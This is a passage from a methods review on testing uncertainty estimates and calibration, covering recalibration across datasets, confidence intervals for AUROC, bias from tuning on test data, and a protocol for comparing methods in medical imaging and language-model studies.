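Recalibration also depends on the error rate of the data used to fit it. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones on every dataset, so it detects errors equally well everywhere. The share of flagged answers that are right would be 53% on a dataset where 10% of all answers are wrong, but only 23% on one where 30% are wrong. Recalibration on the first dataset would give flagged answers a confidence of 0.53, which is 0.30 too high for the second.

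Researchers have tested calibration under distribution shift for years. Bouvier and colleagues list a 2019 study by Ovadia and others that covered rotated digits, blurred photographs and unfamiliar newsgroup topics. A more direct approach is to fit the recalibration on one dataset and score it on another. Mittal and colleagues did this in 2026 with aerial photographs and found that a temperature fitted on two cities often made the results worse in a third.

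A study by Khallaf and Sharoff also shows why such tests are necessary. They trained a classifier to distinguish simple from complex sentences. Its macro F1 (the average F1 over the two classes) was 0.83 on familiar kinds of text and 0.68 on encyclopedia articles. Unless its confidence fell as much as its performance, a classifier recalibrated on the familiar text would be overconfident on the articles. They report that confidence from a single pass became less reliable when the kind of text changed, while Monte Carlo dropout remained more reliable.

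Training methods that improve calibration on one kind of data may not do so on another. Jebeli and colleagues trained classifiers for three eye diseases with a version of focal loss that earlier researchers had developed on everyday photographs. Calibration was worse than with ordinary training for all three diseases, with an ECE of 0.350 instead of 0.257 for age-related macular degeneration, 0.165 instead of 0.045 for diabetic retinopathy, and 0.277 instead of 0.171 for glaucoma. Jebeli and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rarer class when training all the classifiers. That tends to raise the predicted probability of a rare disease, so the choice of loss is probably not the only cause of the poor calibration.

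The same study used 20% of its test images to fit conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. The sets contained the correct diagnosis in 86% to 95% of cases, close to the 90% target. But the fitting and test images came from the same pool, so this result supports fitting on local data but doesn't show that the fit would work at another clinic. A test of whether calibration transfers to a new dataset should compare the original confidences, confidences recalibrated on the old dataset, and confidences recalibrated on a small sample of the new one.

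### How many errors are enough?

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on whichever group is smaller, usually the errors. Hanley and McNeil's formula, a standard approximation, gives the variance of an AUROC of A with e errors and c correct answers as

[A(1 − A) + (e − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (c − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (e × c)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. For an AUROC of 0.80 and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these results:

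| Errors | Correct answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.086 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.009 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Adding correct answers barely reduces the standard error, which is still 0.084 with 10 errors and 9,990 correct answers. The block-sorting robot in the FIPER study failed only 11 times in familiar conditions, so it would be hard to tell a mediocre failure detector from an excellent one from those runs alone.

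The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The tester draws a new test set of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, and recomputes the AUROC. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the co-deletion task, with 24 errors, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues obtained a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 0.91. The formula gives 0.74 to 0.94.

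Comparing two methods requires an interval for the difference between their results. If both methods scored the same cases, an unusually easy sample raises both results, and much of the chance variation cancels out. In a paired bootstrap, the tester computes both results on each new sample and records the difference. Suppose each method's AUROC has a standard error of 0.027. If the methods were tested on separate cases, the difference between their AUROCs is uncertain by about ±0.075. If they were tested on the same cases and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty is only about ±0.034. A true difference of 0.05 would probably go unnoticed with separate cases but not with shared ones.

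Two methods with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily equally good. In the retinal study's test for macular degeneration, the AURC was 0.126 (interval 0.102 to 0.153) for the largest class probability and 0.154 (0.128 to 0.186) for the spread of an ensemble's predictions. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference excluded zero. The glioma study gives intervals for each method but not for the differences, so its overlapping intervals don't show whether some methods were reliably better than others.

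The bootstrap should resample independent units. If a test includes several photographs of each patient or several attempts by an agent at each task, the tester should resample whole patients or tasks, because otherwise the interval will be too narrow. Jebeli and colleagues could not do this fully because some of their datasets lacked patient identifiers. Their intervals also don't include the variation from retraining the networks.

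### Choosing settings on the test data

Most uncertainty methods have settings, such as the dropout rate or the number of samples. If a tester tries several on the test data and reports the best result, chance will inflate the reported score. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.05. If their chance errors were independent, the best of the nine would score about 0.07 too high on average. Chance errors on the same cases are usually correlated, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the excess to about 0.03, which is still enough to change the order of similar methods. Choosing the labels, the measure or the datasets after seeing the results has the same effect.

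Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried nine dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.25. They graph calibration and accuracy at each rate on the test set, so they apparently used it to choose the rate. The calibration and accuracy they report at that rate are therefore probably somewhat optimistic. The effect on error detection should be smaller, because they didn't choose the rate for its AUROC at detecting errors. Choosing the rate on part of the training data would have avoided the problem.

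### Does the best method stay the best?

The retinal and glioma studies each report results on several tasks and measures, and no single method performs best on all of them in either study.

Jebeli and colleagues tested three classifiers for each disease. Two used networks that had learned from everyday photographs, one with ordinary training and one with focal loss. The third used a network that had learned from retinal photographs. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) of three scores. Test-time augmentation, described earlier, uses altered versions of each photograph.

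| Disease | Classifier | Largest class probability | Test-time augmentation | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | Everyday images | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| | Retinal images | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| | Focal loss | 0.072 | 0.116 | 0.171 |
| Macular degeneration | Everyday images | 0.126 | 0.052 | 0.154 |
| | Retinal images | 0.162 | 0.072 | 0.181 |
| | Focal loss | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.165 |
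| Diabetic retinopathy | Everyday images | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| | Retinal images | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.194 |
| | Focal loss | 0.163 | 0.267 | 0.269 |

Test-time augmentation would have looked worth using in a study of macular degeneration with the first two classifiers, but not in a study of diabetic retinopathy. In all nine rows, the ensemble's spread is worse than the largest class probability, which takes a single pass, and no other comparison has the same result in every row.

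The choice of measure can reverse which method looks better, even for the same task and network. For glaucoma with the retinal network, test-time augmentation has a slightly better AURC than the largest class probability. It also lets the classifier accept 59% of cases at a 5% error rate, compared with 50% for the largest class probability. But if the classifier must accept 90% of cases, its error rate is 13.4% with augmentation and 9.8% with the largest class probability.

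In the glioma study, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks, and a combination of the two. For IDH mutations, dropout had the best precision–recall area and the combination had the best AURC. For tumour grade, the ensemble had the best AUROC and precision–recall area but the worst AURC. Most of these differences were small.

One larger difference came from outlining the tumour, where an outline counted as an error if it matched the expert's poorly. Dropout had a precision–recall area of 0.82 and the ensemble 0.65, but dropout also had a higher error rate, 17% compared with 13%. Dividing each area by its error rate gives almost the same value, 4.95 for dropout and 4.91 for the ensemble, so dropout's apparent advantage may come largely from its poorer outlines.

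*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods for estimating uncertainty on five language models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming problems. Deg and EigV, which measure agreement among sampled answers, performed best overall across seven measures. However, results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. The best overall method is therefore a sensible first choice for a new task, but it still needs to be tested on that task.

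### A protocol for comparing methods

These steps would prevent most of the problems above:

1. Use several datasets that differ in topic and difficulty, and report the number of errors and the error rate for each. Aim for at least 100 errors per dataset, and more if the methods are likely to be close.
2. Label free-text answers with several judges and prompts, and compute the results separately for each before averaging. Check a random sample against human labels, and include at least one task with an exact check.
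3. Include baselines that cost almost nothing, such as answer length, the largest class probability or, for agents, the number of steps taken. The baseline should suit the task. When Bouvier and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar data, the average distance to the ten nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.64, while no uncertainty score exceeded 0.58.
4. Choose all settings, thresholds and measures before looking at the test results, using separate data.
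5. Report accuracy, a calibration measure, AUROC for detecting errors, and a measure that combines ranking with accuracy, such as AUGRC. If users will accept a known share of answers, add the error rate at that coverage.
6. Test any recalibration on a dataset that played no part in fitting it.
7. Give a 95% interval for each result and for the paired difference between each method and the best simple baseline.
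8. Publish the results for every dataset, along with the score and label for each case. An average over datasets can hide a method that fails badly on one of them, and the individual scores allow other researchers to apply different measures or labels.
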